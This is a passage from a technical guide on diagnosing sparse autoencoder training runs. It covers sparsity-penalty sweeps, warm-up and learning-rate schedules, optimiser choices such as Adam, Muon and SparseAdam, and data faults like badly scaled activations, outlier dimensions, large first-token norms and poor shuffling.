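| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% | 1.49 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% | 0.37 |
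| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% | 1.44 |

At every site, a larger λ lowers L0 and L1, raises the error and lowers the loss recovered. A healthy sweep should show this pattern.

In the one-layer model, λ times L0 is close to 200 in all three runs, which suggests that doubling λ halves L0. This rule doesn't hold in the four-layer model's residual stream, where doubling λ from 5 to 10 cut L0 to about a quarter. A few short runs at a new site are a safer way to find the right λ than extrapolating from another layer.

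The average value of an active latent rises with λ, even though a stronger penalty shrinks each value. The penalty removes weak activations first, so the ones that remain are larger on average.

None of these columns shows which λ is best. Anthropic chose the λ values that gave the most useful latents for later analysis. Whether there is a correct L0 is a separate question.

### Which losses and coefficients are comparable

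The total loss includes λ, so the run with the smallest λ tends to have the lowest total whether or not it is the best SAE. Comparing runs fairly requires recomputing each total at the same λ. The next table does this for the one-layer runs, assuming an activation variance of 512 (needed to convert the normalised MSE back to MSE). The run with the lowest total in each column stays the same for any variance between about 344 and 687.

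| Trained at | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 50 | 102 | 188 |
| λ = 5 | 57 | 92 | 150 |
| λ = 10 | 81 | 103 | 138 |

The runs' totals at their own λ are 50, 92 and 138, but these don't show which run is better because each uses a different λ. Totals within a column share the same λ and can be compared, and the lowest in each column belongs to the run trained at that λ. If a run has a higher total at its own λ than a neighbouring run does, its training has missed a better solution that the neighbouring run reached.

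This test follows from what it means to minimise the loss. Let M₁ and P₁ be the MSE and unweighted penalty of a run trained at λ₁, and M₂ and P₂ those of a run trained at a larger λ₂. If both runs reached their lowest possible loss, then

M₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ M₂ + λ₁P₂

M₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ M₁ + λ₂P₁

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so the penalty P can't rise as λ increases. The first inequality then implies that the MSE can't fall. In an L1 sweep, a clear violation of either rule means that at least one run trained badly. The argument doesn't apply to L0, which isn't part of the L1 loss.

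Values of λ from different codebases need converting. Wright and Sharkey's 0.002, for example, becomes 0.002 × 512 ≈ 1.0 in code that sums the squared error instead of averaging it. Code that also averages the penalty over the m latents weakens it by a factor of m. The right λ also depends on the scale of the inputs, so Anthropic's suggested value applies only to activations scaled the way Anthropic scales them.

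Values of λ may not be comparable even within one paper. On attention outputs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got an L0 of 50 from an L1 SAE at λ = 0.00003 and an L0 of 55 from a Gated SAE at λ = 0.0002. The two SAE types have different losses, and the team also rescaled the reconstruction error for the L1 SAEs.

### Spotting an outlying run

The Gated SAE paper includes results for individual runs, some of which went wrong. The table compares L1 SAEs at two sites in Gemma-7B, all with 196,608 latents and a learning rate of 0.00075. "Live" is the share of latents that were not dead.

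| λ | Attention, layer 20: L0 | Loss recovered | Live | Residual stream, layer 13: L0 | Loss recovered | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 69.0% | 79% | 14.3 | 96.8% | 98% |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 83.0% | 92% | 22.2 | 97.7% | 26% |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 89.5% | 97% | 29.0 | 97.6% | 9% |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 92.5% | 96% | 56.6 | 98.5% | 16% |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 96.6% | 79% | 101.3 | 97.8% | 5% |

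The attention sweep is healthy. In the residual-stream sweep, the loss recovered barely improves as L0 grows sevenfold, because most of the dictionary is dead in every run except the first. A plot of L0 against λ would not show this problem, since L0 rises smoothly as λ falls. Another run at this site, with λ = 0.00005 and a learning rate of 0.001, kept 65% of its latents alive. Its loss recovered was 98.7% with about 30 active latents, higher than that of the run in the last row with 101.

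Too strong a penalty can't be causing these deaths, because they are worst where λ is smallest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it hard to predict which runs would have many dead latents. Resampling also complicated their sweeps, because it raised both L0 and the loss recovered.

A small departure from the trend may be noise. Two L1 SAEs on the layer 20 MLP had the same λ, learning rate and width but ended with L0s of 68 and 76, with 53% and 66% of their latents alive. Three Gated SAEs with matching settings on the layer 20 residual stream were closer, with L0s between 28.0 and 29.3. Repeating one setting in the sweep gives a rough estimate of how much variation to expect.

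Loss recovered can also exaggerate a difference between SAEs when the site has little effect on the model's loss. Removing the layer 13 MLP's output raises Gemma's loss by only 0.045. One SAE trained there recovered 51% of that increase with 11 active latents, and another recovered 47% with 23. The second looks like a failed run, but its loss is only 0.0017 higher. MSE is a better guide at such sites.

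Four of the Gated SAEs have a negative L0 in the published results, as low as −851. L0 counts active latents and can't be negative, so these values are measurement errors. All four SAEs had a very small λ, which would make the true L0 high, so integer overflow is a plausible cause.

### When L0 changes and little else does

L0 is less stable than the other metrics. In the Anthropic runs, it fell by 30% while MSE and L1 changed by less than 1%.

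L0 can fall sharply while L1 and the reconstruction barely change, because L0 counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Suppose an input activates 70 latents with a value of 1 and 30 with a value of 0.02. The L1 penalty is proportional to 70.6. If the 30 weak latents stop firing, L0 falls by 30%, but L1 falls by only 0.8%, and the reconstruction hardly changes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that standard SAEs tend to have a fair number of latents with very low values.

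Two runs with different L0 may differ only in weak activations. One way to check is to recount L0 with a small cutoff, such as 1% of each latent's maximum value, and see whether the counts then agree. This problem mostly affects ReLU SAEs, which have neither a learned threshold nor a fixed number of active latents.

When Anthropic evaluates a change to its recipe, it looks for a consistent drop of at least 1% in the total loss across several values of λ, dictionary sizes and models, comparing runs only at the same λ. It avoids relying on L0 for this evaluation.

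### Too strong, too weak or raised too fast

| Fault | L0 | Reconstruction | Dead latents | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ too high | near zero, or far below the target | poor and too small | many | halve λ |
| λ too low | hundreds or more | very good | varies | double λ |
| λ raised too fast | may be normal | worse than expected for that L0 | a jump during warm-up that persists | same final λ, longer warm-up |

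Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained an SAE on the layer 16 attention outputs of Pythia-2.8B with λ = 0.00045, which was much too high. Its L0 was 0.3, 20% of its latents were alive and its reconstruction bias was 0.55. The loss recovered was −3.5%, meaning its reconstructions did slightly worse than replacing the activations with zeros. At λ = 0.0001, with the same width and learning rate, L0 was 9.5, 88% of latents were alive and the loss recovered was 60%.

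Loss recovered doesn't always reveal a collapse. Two SAEs trained on the layer 27 attention outputs of Gemma-7B had an L0 that rounds to 0.0 but a loss recovered of 121%. Replacing the activations at that site with their mean lowered the model's loss on the evaluation data, so an SAE that output little more than a constant scored above 100%.

A λ that is too low is harder to notice because the reconstruction metrics improve. The attention SAE with 330 active latents has the best loss recovered in its sweep, but it has little of the sparsity that makes an SAE useful. High L0 and many dense latents are the main warning signs.

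When λ rises too fast, latents can die before they have learned a useful direction. Early in training, a random decoder vector v lines up poorly with the error r, so r · v is often below λ/2 and the penalty pushes the latent's activation towards zero. If λ starts near zero, the latent has time to learn a useful direction first. Decode Research recommends a slow increase for this reason. The clearest test is a longer warm-up that ends at the same λ, so that only the speed of the increase changes.

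An L0 that doesn't respond to λ often indicates a fault, but it can also result from the SAE's design. When Gao and colleagues tested one version of ProLU, an activation function with learned thresholds, L0 stayed below 25 even at small λ. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with an adaptive L1 penalty, which gives latents different weights, settled near the true sparsity of the artificial data, so there was no range of L0 values to choose from.

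### How long the warm-up should last

Anthropic lengthened its sparsity warm-up from the first 5% of training in April 2024 to the entire run by January 2025. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of vision models, also warms up over the whole run. The table shows how much published recipes differ. Some of its step counts are calculated from the batch size.

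| Recipe | λ rises over | Steps | Activations during the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | first 5% | 10,000 | 41 million |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | whole run | varies | varies |
| Karvonen and colleagues | first 2% | 5,000 | 10 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | fixed number of steps | 50,000 | 205 million |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | whole run | 6,100 | 100 million |
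| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, L1 SAEs | first third | 65,000 | 67 million |

With a short warm-up, most of the run uses the final λ, so L0 has time to settle. If the warm-up lasts the whole run, L0 should still be falling near the end, and L0 measured halfway through reflects half the final λ. With this schedule, runs of different lengths have different λ at the same step, so their checkpoints are comparable only where λ is equal.

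In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, while λ is still rising from 80% to 100% of its final value. The SAE may therefore not fully adjust to the final λ, and its L0 could end slightly higher than if training had continued.

There is little evidence on which schedule is better. Anthropic also changed the activation rule, penalty, initialisation, batch size and learning rate between its two recipes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up. A long warm-up suits the 2025 recipe because about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, so L0 has to fall a lot. For a ReLU SAE with L1, a 5% warm-up is a reasonable starting point, and a longer one is worth trying if many latents die while the penalty rises.

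### Reducing k in TopK runs

A TopK run can start with a large k and reduce it, which has much the same purpose as raising λ slowly. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) did this on images of handwritten digits, lowering k from 100 to 15 over the first half of training. With k = 15 from the start, a few hidden units captured groups of similar images early on and kept ranking in the top 15, so the others got no gradient.

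He et al. tested a schedule for k on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, lowering it from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of steps. Almost all latents were active throughout training, whereas with k fixed at 50 they didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through. The run with the schedule converged faster, but both reached the same final MSE. Many dead latents early in a fixed-k run may therefore be temporary, and the final MSE wouldn't show whether a run had used a schedule.

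More recent results also suggest a small benefit. *SoftSAE* (2026), which trains with a gradual version of the top-k rule, found modest but consistent gains from lowering k and sharpening the rule during training. *CSRv2* (2026), a study of very sparse embeddings, compared linear, exponential and cosine schedules and found fairly similar improvements with all three.

When L0 is changed during training, the direction of the change matters more than its shape. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on data where the correct L0 was 11, and moved L0 to that value over the first 25,000 of 30,000 steps. An SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents after 5,000 steps at the correct value. According to the paper, the likely explanation is that incorrect latents reconstruct better than correct ones when L0 is too low, so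 the SAE learns them and does not easily unlearn them. It is therefore better to restart a run whose k or L0 was too low early on than to correct it midway.

### Aiming for an L0 directly

Some recipes avoid tuning λ by specifying the L0 they want. McDougall and colleagues sweep over a target T and use the penalty

penalty = λ (2/T) (L0 − T)²

where L0 is the count on each input. Below the target, this penalty pushes L0 back up, so a collapse to zero is less likely than with an ordinary L0 penalty. Its slope is 4λ(L0 − T)/T, which equals the ordinary penalty's slope of λ when L0 is 25% above the target. At twice the target it is four times as large, although the paper says that the two roughly match there. A λ copied from an ordinary JumpReLU run may therefore be too strong.

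Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the ordinary penalty but multiply λ by a factor that the code adjusts after every batch. The factor rises when a running average of L0 is above the target and falls when it is below. Each adjustment is at most 0.03%, and about a hundred times smaller when L0 is already moving towards the target. At the maximum rate, the factor takes about 15,000 steps to grow from 1 to its upper limit of 100, so a short run may end before L0 reaches the target.

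With either method, as in a TopK run, an L0 close to the target shows only that the control worked. For the adjustable version, the factor is the number to log. If it reaches its upper limit while L0 is too high, the latents aren't responding to the penalty, and raising the limit is unlikely to help until the cause is clear.

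## Learning rate, optimiser and schedule

The sparsity coefficient λ determines which weights minimise the loss, and the learning rate determines how close training gets to them. A bad learning rate is easy to mistake for a bad λ because both can change L0 and the number of dead latents. Training at two or three learning rates with the same λ usually shows which is causing the problem.

### Symptoms of a bad learning rate

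| Rate | Loss | Dead latents | L0 (ReLU or JumpReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | smooth, still falling at the end | often few, but many if the activations have a large mean | high and still falling |
| Somewhat too high | falls fast, then flattens early | may rise early in the run | settles, with more jitter |
| Far too high | spikes, diverges or becomes NaN | may jump suddenly | erratic |

A low learning rate leaves L0 high because the sparsity penalty takes many steps to silence latents that fire by accident. A weak λ also leaves L0 high, but in that case L0 has levelled off by the end of training and the reconstruction is very good, whereas an undertrained SAE has a mediocre reconstruction.

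Whether a learning rate is too low also depends on the length of the run. Adam typically moves a weight by at most about one learning rate per step, so the sum of the rates over all steps roughly limits how far a weight can travel. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses a rate of 0.00005 for 200,000 steps, with a decay at the end, which gives a limit of 9. The example run in Decode Research's guide uses the same rate for only 30,000 steps, which gives a limit of 1.35. That may be plenty for the example's tiny model, but copying a rate without the number of steps can leave a larger SAE undertrained.

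The number of dead latents is the least reliable symptom of a badly set learning rate, because a higher one can kill latents or, as in one of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gemma-7B runs, keep more of them alive.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the mean of the activations. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on many models at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. The share of dead latents varied widely with the rate unless the activations were mean-centred, in which case it stayed low at every rate. On artificial data with γ = 40, the centred SAEs recovered the true features at every rate, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98. If the dead count varies widely with the rate, it's worth measuring γ before tuning the rate further.

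The paper's appendix states that changing the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents on the artificial data from near zero to over 90%, with or without preprocessing. The figure it cites contradicts this, showing few dead latents in centred SAEs at any learning rate.

In uncentred runs, the learning rate also affects how many latents die while the SAE is learning the mean. Simon and colleagues found that very high rates made the winning latents shrink more abruptly, which pushed more of the others below zero. Very low rates slowed this phase, and fewer latents died.

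### Separating a bad rate from a bad penalty

The learning rate doesn't appear in the loss formula, so runs with the same λ have directly comparable total losses whatever their rates. The lowest total belongs to the run that came closest to the optimum. An invented sweep at one value of λ, with a target L0 of 30, shows how to use this:

| Rate | Total loss | L0 | Total loss, twice the steps | L0, twice the steps |
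|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.26 | 150 | 0.22 | 90 |
| 0.00005 | 0.20 | 62 | 0.20 | 60 |
| 0.0003 | 0.23 | 57 | 0.23 | 57 |

The lowest learning rate is too low, because more training improves both the loss and L0. The highest is too high, because the loss levels off above the level the middle run reaches. The middle run is the best trained of the three, and its L0 is still 60. Only that last result is evidence that λ needs to be larger.

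The learning-rate sweep is worth repeating at other values of λ when compute allows. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues combined four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0004 with five L1 coefficients. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* also sweeps both for each setting. TopK runs only need a sweep over the learning rate, and Simon and colleagues kept the run with the lowest MSE. Choosing by MSE would fail in an L1 sweep because the weakest penalty usually gives the lowest MSE.

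Tuning the learning rate on short runs tends to give a rate that is too high for a long one. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget. They kept the rate constant during each run, so decaying it at the end would probably reduce this difference.

In the same experiments, the largest learning rate that still converged fell as the dictionary grew, in proportion to 1/√n for n latents. If 0.0004 is the limit for 32,768 latents, the limit for 2.1 million, 64 times as many, is about 0.00005. A rate that worked in a small pilot can therefore make the full-size run diverge. The choice of layer matters less, since the best rate varied by less than a factor of two across layers and sites in GPT-2 small.

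### Published recipes

*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and McDougall and colleagues trained the successors to those SAEs. A dash in the table means the recipe doesn't specify the setting.

| Recipe | Date | Peak rate | Batch size | Rate warm-up | Rate decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2024 | 0.00005 | 2,048 or 4,096 | – | linear to zero over the last 20% |
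| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | extrapolated from smaller runs | 131,072 | none | none |
| *Gemma Scope* | August 2024 | 0.00007 | 4,096 | 1,000 steps, starting at a tenth | – |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | 0.0002 | 32,768 | – | linear to zero over the last 20% |
| McDougall and colleagues | September 2025 | 0.00007 | 4,096 | 1,000 steps, starting at a tenth | – |
| Stevens | November 2025 | – | – | linear | cosine to zero |
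| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | November 2025 | swept | 16,384 | 500 steps | cosine to zero |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | February 2026 | 0.0003 | 1,024 | – | linear to zero over the last third |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | November 2026 | 0.0001 | 4,096 | 1,000 steps | none |
| Decode Research, example run | undated | 0.00005 | 4,096 | none | linear to zero over the last 20% |

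All these recipes use Adam. The SAELens library from Decode Research keeps the learning rate constant by default, although its example run decays it.

Anthropic quadrupled its suggested learning rate between 2024 and 2025 while making its batches 8 to 16 times larger. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, and a common rule of thumb for Adam is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, which would mean an increase of 2.8 to 4 times here. But Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason, and it changed much of the recipe at the same time.

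Gao and colleagues tested their choices most thoroughly. None of the decay schedules they tried consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, and they found no major benefit from tuning Adam's momentum settings. With suitable settings, different batch sizes converged to the same loss. But their learning rate sweeps were coarse, and they describe the individual fits behind their scaling rules as noisy.

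The other recipes are mostly settings that worked. Anthropic didn't test every choice in its two recipes separately. Decode Research warns that its defaults may not be optimal for real SAEs and suggests copying the saved settings of a published SAE. McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate for dictionaries from about 16,000 to a million latents. By the 1/√n rule, the highest workable rate falls about eightfold over that range, so a rate safe for the widest SAE may be needlessly low for the narrowest.

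Gradient clipping is another choice with little published testing. Anthropic and Stevens shrink the gradient whenever its overall norm exceeds 1, which stops one unusual batch from dominating Adam's running averages. Anthropic suspected in 2024 that a better initialisation might make clipping unnecessary, but still used it in 2025. Gao and colleagues used clipping for GPT-4 but not for GPT-2 small. They found that clipping substantially affected the loss at a limited compute budget, but not at convergence.

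The effect of a gradient clipping threshold of 1 depends on how the codebase computes the loss. If the code averages the squared error over d entries instead of summing it, the gradient of that term is d times smaller and clipping may never take effect. Logging the share of clipped steps shows whether it does.

### An early ranking from a one-layer model

One practitioner tried to rank the parts of the recipe by importance, using SAEs on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The order was:

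1. the number of latents
2. resampling
3. a learning-rate warm-up, both at the start and after each resampling
4. the learning rate itself
5. shuffling the activations

The main runs used up to 131,000 latents, a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0012, and were evaluated on L0 and loss recovered. Each warm-up raised the learning rate from a tenth of its normal value to the full value over 1,000 steps. Warm-up noticeably improved the loss recovered by the widest SAEs, but it mattered less than using Anthropic's resampling procedure instead of ordinary random reinitialisation.

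Runs with lower learning rates seemed to end with a higher L0 and no better loss recovered, which is consistent with undertraining. These runs stopped very early, so they don't show whether a lower rate produces a worse SAE or only trains it more slowly. The practitioner had little confidence in this result.

Shuffling came last because three runs without it were among the best at their L0, which surprised the practitioner. Bricken and colleagues thought shuffling was important, and a few runs on one small model aren't enough to show they were wrong.

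The ranking is most useful as a list of things to try, because it consists of guesses based on unpolished experiments. Most runs used only about 245 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Bricken and colleagues. Loss recovered is also a poor measure of whether the latents are interpretable. Dictionary size ranks first partly because of the choice of measures, since a wider SAE can usually reconstruct better at the same L0.

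### Adam after a long silence

The way Adam sets its step size offers a likely reason why a warm-up helps after resampling. Adam keeps one running average of the gradient, m, and another of its square, v. Ignoring a small constant, each step has the size

learning rate × m / √v

With the usual settings, each new gradient g contributes 0.1g to m and 0.001g² to v. Bricken and colleagues' procedure resets both averages to zero for resampled latents. The first step afterwards is then

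0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2 learning rates

If the gradient stays constant after resampling, Adam's steps for the resampled latents grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps and are still 1.26 times the learning rate after 1,000. Adam corrects for these oversized steps at the start of a run, but the correction depends on a step counter that many resampling routines don't reset. Warming up from a tenth of the learning rate over 1,000 steps keeps every step below 1.3 times the full learning rate in this example. Resetting the counter for the resampled latents should have a similar effect.

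The same thing can happen without resampling. When a latent stays silent for thousands of steps, both of Adam's averages decay to almost nothing. If it then fires once, the first step is again 3.2 learning rates, and momentum brings the total to about 32. On an input with 4,096 entries of average size 1, a learning rate of 0.0001 could shift the pre-activation by as much as 13, which is easily enough to silence the latent again. Simon and colleagues list this among the causes of death during training.

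*Gemma Scope* uses no momentum, so m is the current gradient. This prevents a latent from drifting after it fires, but its first update after a long period without firing can be as much as 32 times the learning rate.

These figures assume that epsilon, the small constant Adam adds to √v, is negligible. It may not be for rare latents, because averaging over a large batch makes their gradients tiny. If √v is 10⁻⁹, the common epsilon of 10⁻⁸ reduces the step to 9% of its normal size. Gao and colleagues often used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would reduce it to only 62%. They found that the exact value hardly mattered once it was small enough. Epsilon is worth checking if rare latents learn unusually slowly in a run with very large batches.

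### Why the loss drops when the rate decays

In a run with Anthropic's schedule, the loss often starts falling faster after a long stretch of slow progress, when the learning rate begins to decay for the last 20% of training. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep bouncing around the solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which can reduce the loss even if the SAE learns nothing new.

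The size of this effect is easy to calculate for plain gradient descent on one weight w. Suppose the loss is ½hw² and the gradient has random noise with variance s². At a small constant rate η, the weight settles into fluctuations with a variance of about ηs²/(2h), and the average loss above the minimum is

½h × ηs²/(2h) = ηs²/4

With SGD, halving the learning rate halves the excess loss caused by noise in the weights, and slowly reducing the rate to zero removes that excess. Adam scales its steps differently, but the excess still shrinks with the rate. A large drop in loss as the rate decays therefore suggests that the constant rate was leaving a lot of noise in the weights. If the loss hardly drops, the rate was probably already low, and a loss that is still too high has some other cause.

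Learning rate decay lowers the loss near the end of training, so a run that stops before it looks worse than it is. Suppose run A stopped before the decay, at step 150,000 of 200,000, with an MSE of 0.130, and run B finished with 0.124. If the decay lowered B's loss by 0.010, the same drop would have brought A to about 0.120, which is lower than B's final loss. A fair comparison uses the losses of both runs at the same step before the decay. If only a checkpoint of the unfinished run survives, training it briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero gives a better estimate of its final loss.

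Averaging the weights over recent steps also cancels some of the bouncing. Gao and colleagues did this in all their experiments, averaging over roughly 1,000 steps, and found that it let them use slightly higher learning rates. It may also be why decay schedules didn't consistently help them. Early in a run, the averaged weights lag behind the current ones and usually have a higher loss, so a comparison shouldn't mix the two loss curves.

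With a cosine decay, the learning rate falls throughout the run and the loss curve has no visible bend. In the recipe from *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, the rate has fallen to about 11% of its peak when λ reaches 80% of its final value. L0 may therefore end slightly too high, as it may with Anthropic's 2025 recipe.

Decaying the learning rate may also reduce the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw fewer of them when they decayed the rate of an SAE trained for a limited compute budget, though they call this anecdotal. Decay isn't necessary for a low count, since the runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* kept a constant rate after warm-up and had at most three dead latents.

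### Muon, Signum and SparseAdam

EleutherAI's SAE training library, sparsify, offers two alternatives to Adam. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the weight's momentum to set the direction. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once and adjusts the update to be about equally large in every direction. A practitioner using the library reported fixing dead latents with either optimiser and training in about half the time.

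That report included no dead-latent counts or matched runs, so it justifies little more than trying these optimisers. The learning rate still matters with Muon. In another informal test, which stacked several TopK layers on a small language model, lowering the learning rate from its preset value cut the share of dead latents to around 3% without hurting performance.

Neither optimiser can directly revive a latent that has never fired, because both turn a zero gradient into a zero update. They could still prevent latents from dying by giving larger updates to those with small gradients. However, a large activation mean would still be a problem. Simon and colleagues tested sign-based updates without momentum at γ = 20. The encoder and decoder weights learned the mean within a few thousand steps, but when the mean had a length of 200 or more, the bias had barely moved after a million steps.

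The closest evidence on Muon's speed comes from a different kind of autoencoder, whose latents are quadratic functions of the input. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, report that Muon sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam. They used a learning rate of 0.03 with Muon, hundreds of times higher than the Adam rates in the table, so anyone switching optimisers needs a new learning-rate sweep.

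*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) directly compares natural and ordinary gradients, also on a model class other than ordinary SAEs. Natural gradients adjust each update for how strongly the weights affect the model's output distribution. The version that used them for both inference and learning recovered known features better after 1,000 updates than separately tuned versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. The choice of optimiser can matter a great deal, but ordinary SAEs may not benefit as much.

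SparseAdam has better evidence for reducing dead latents. It updates Adam's running averages only for latents that received a gradient, so the averages don't decay while a latent is silent. Wang and colleagues tested it on attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, where latents die unusually often. Active Subspace Initialization alone left many latents dead in the largest dictionaries. Adding SparseAdam brought the share of dead latents below 1% and gave the best loss at large scale. SparseAdam is the first alternative to try when latents start alive and die later.

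## Data and code faults that imitate training failures

Faults in the code that collects activations or measures the SAE can produce the same curves as a badly chosen λ or learning rate. Tuning those settings then wastes compute. Most of these faults take minutes to test for, often without training anything.

### Activations on the wrong scale

Activations differ in size between layers and between models, and a fixed λ doesn't adjust to them. Suppose an SAE has a squared error of 20 and latent values that sum to 8, with λ = 5. If every activation doubles and the SAE simply doubles its latent values and biases, the squared error quadruples but the L1 term only doubles:

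| Activations | Squared error | λ × L1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5 × 8 = 40 | 60 |
| Doubled | 80 | 5 × 16 = 80 | 160 |

The error now makes up half of the loss instead of a third. For any squared error M and L1 term P,

4M + λ(2P) = 4(M + (λ/2)P)

so training on doubled activations is equivalent to training on the original ones with half the λ, which can raise L0 nearly fourfold. With an L0 penalty, which ignores the size of latent values, doubling the activations is like dividing λ by four. TopK SAEs have no penalty to unbalance, but their biases have twice as far to move at the same learning rate.

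The usual symptom of unnormalized activations is an L0 that varies widely between layers at the same λ. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes this in SAEs trained on all the layers of GPT-2. It limits latent values to between 0 and 1, which made the L1 term independent of the size of the inputs but slowed convergence. A simpler recipe, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025, multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average activation has length √d. The same λ then has the same effect in models of different sizes.

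It isn't always obvious whether a codebase rescales the error term. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) used one λ for 12 SAEs, and L0 rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. One explanation was that later layers have larger activations, which weakens the penalty. But a commenter thought the code divided the squared error by the variance, which would strengthen the penalty in later layers. Another pointed to a square root in the code, which would leave the balance unchanged. One way to check is to set the biases of a ReLU SAE to zero and double a batch of activations. The logged L1 term should double and the error term should quadruple. If the error term changes by any other factor, the code is rescaling it.

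An SAE trained on rescaled activations needs its inputs rescaled by the same constant whenever someone uses it. A SAELens changelog entry, reproduced by Safety CLI, records the addition of this constant to saved checkpoints. Without the constant, a good SAE receives inputs at the wrong scale and looks like a failed one.

### One dimension out of 1,024

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case that looked like a recording bug. TopK SAEs trained on Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong, had about 80% dead latents from the start. The group recorded 300,000 activation vectors from Bird-MAE and from DINOv3, which they knew to be well behaved, and plotted a histogram of the individual entries. Bird-MAE had a separate cluster of values between about 2,550 and 4,625, all from dimension 296, while most other dimensions stayed between −10 and 10.

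The group traced this dimension through the model and found that its value jumped to about 2,200 after the first block and stayed large. The block's MLP caused the jump, so the recording code was correct. Bird-MAE itself is unaffected, because its normalisation layers multiply this dimension by almost zero before later layers use it.

The group fixed the problem by recording activations after the normalisation layer. Subtracting the mean would remove the constant offset that kills latents, but it probably wouldn't solve the whole problem, since this dimension also varies by some 2,000 units and would still dominate the variance. The disadvantage of recording after normalisation is that the SAE then describes the input to the MLP instead of the residual stream. Any test that puts reconstructions back into the model has to insert them at the same point.

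### First tokens with enormous norms

Many language models produce a very large activation at the first position of a text. In a discussion of *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, the author notes that the largest dimension, number 447, is massive only at that position. (BOS is the beginning-of-sequence token that many models expect before a text.)

A few very long activation vectors can dominate the error. Suppose texts are 128 tokens long, the first activation has length 3,000 and the other 127 have length 100. The first token then contributes 9 million to the sum of squared lengths, and the others contribute 1.27 million together. If the SAE reconstructs the first token perfectly but misses 30% of the variance elsewhere, it still explains about 96% of the total. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the same SAE would explain only about 84%, so a change in text length alone can look like a change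 in SAE quality.

Unusually large first-token activations typically cause a sudden early drop in loss, when the SAE learns the first-token direction, and a latent with huge values at the first position. A plot of the average activation norm at each position is quick to make and shows the problem directly. The simplest fix is to exclude the first position from training and evaluation.

Filtering by position is safer than filtering by token. *Massive Activations* compared ways of obtaining a token's typical activation from a very short prompt. Putting another token in front, even a random one, worked much better than giving the model the token alone, although Gemma models did best with their own beginning-of-sequence token. Whatever token comes first is therefore likely to have an unusual activation.

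Software can also fail to add that token. According to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), SAELens fixed a bug on 8 October 2025 that affected its option to add the token when texts were kept separate. In an affected run, a filter that looked for the token's ID would have removed nothing, leaving the outliers in the data.

### Poorly shuffled activations

Tokens from the same text have similar activations, so a batch made of a few long texts contains less information than its size suggests. If the gradients of two tokens from the same text have correlation ρ, and a batch contains whole texts of T tokens, the variance of the average gradient is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

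1 + (T − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a batch of 4,096 tokens is as noisy as about 300 independent tokens if the texts are 128 tokens long, and about 40 if they are 1,024 tokens long. The loss then jumps around as if the learning rate were too high, and latents for topics missing from recent batches may look dead.

Most training code keeps a buffer of activations from many texts and draws each batch from it at random. Bloom used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, enough for nearly 4,000 texts of 128 tokens, and refilled and reshuffled it whenever half had been used. In its example settings for storing activations on disk, OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* uses a buffer of 16,384 activations and texts of 1,024 tokens, so the buffer holds the equivalent of only 16 texts. A quick check is to count the different texts in a batch.

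Poor shuffling doesn't always do visible harm. The early ranking that put shuffling last comes from *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, where the unshuffled runs still read documents in random order. Each batch contained about 32 sequences of 128 tokens, so the data was more varied than "unshuffled" suggests. A second early test, on another model, gave ambiguous results.

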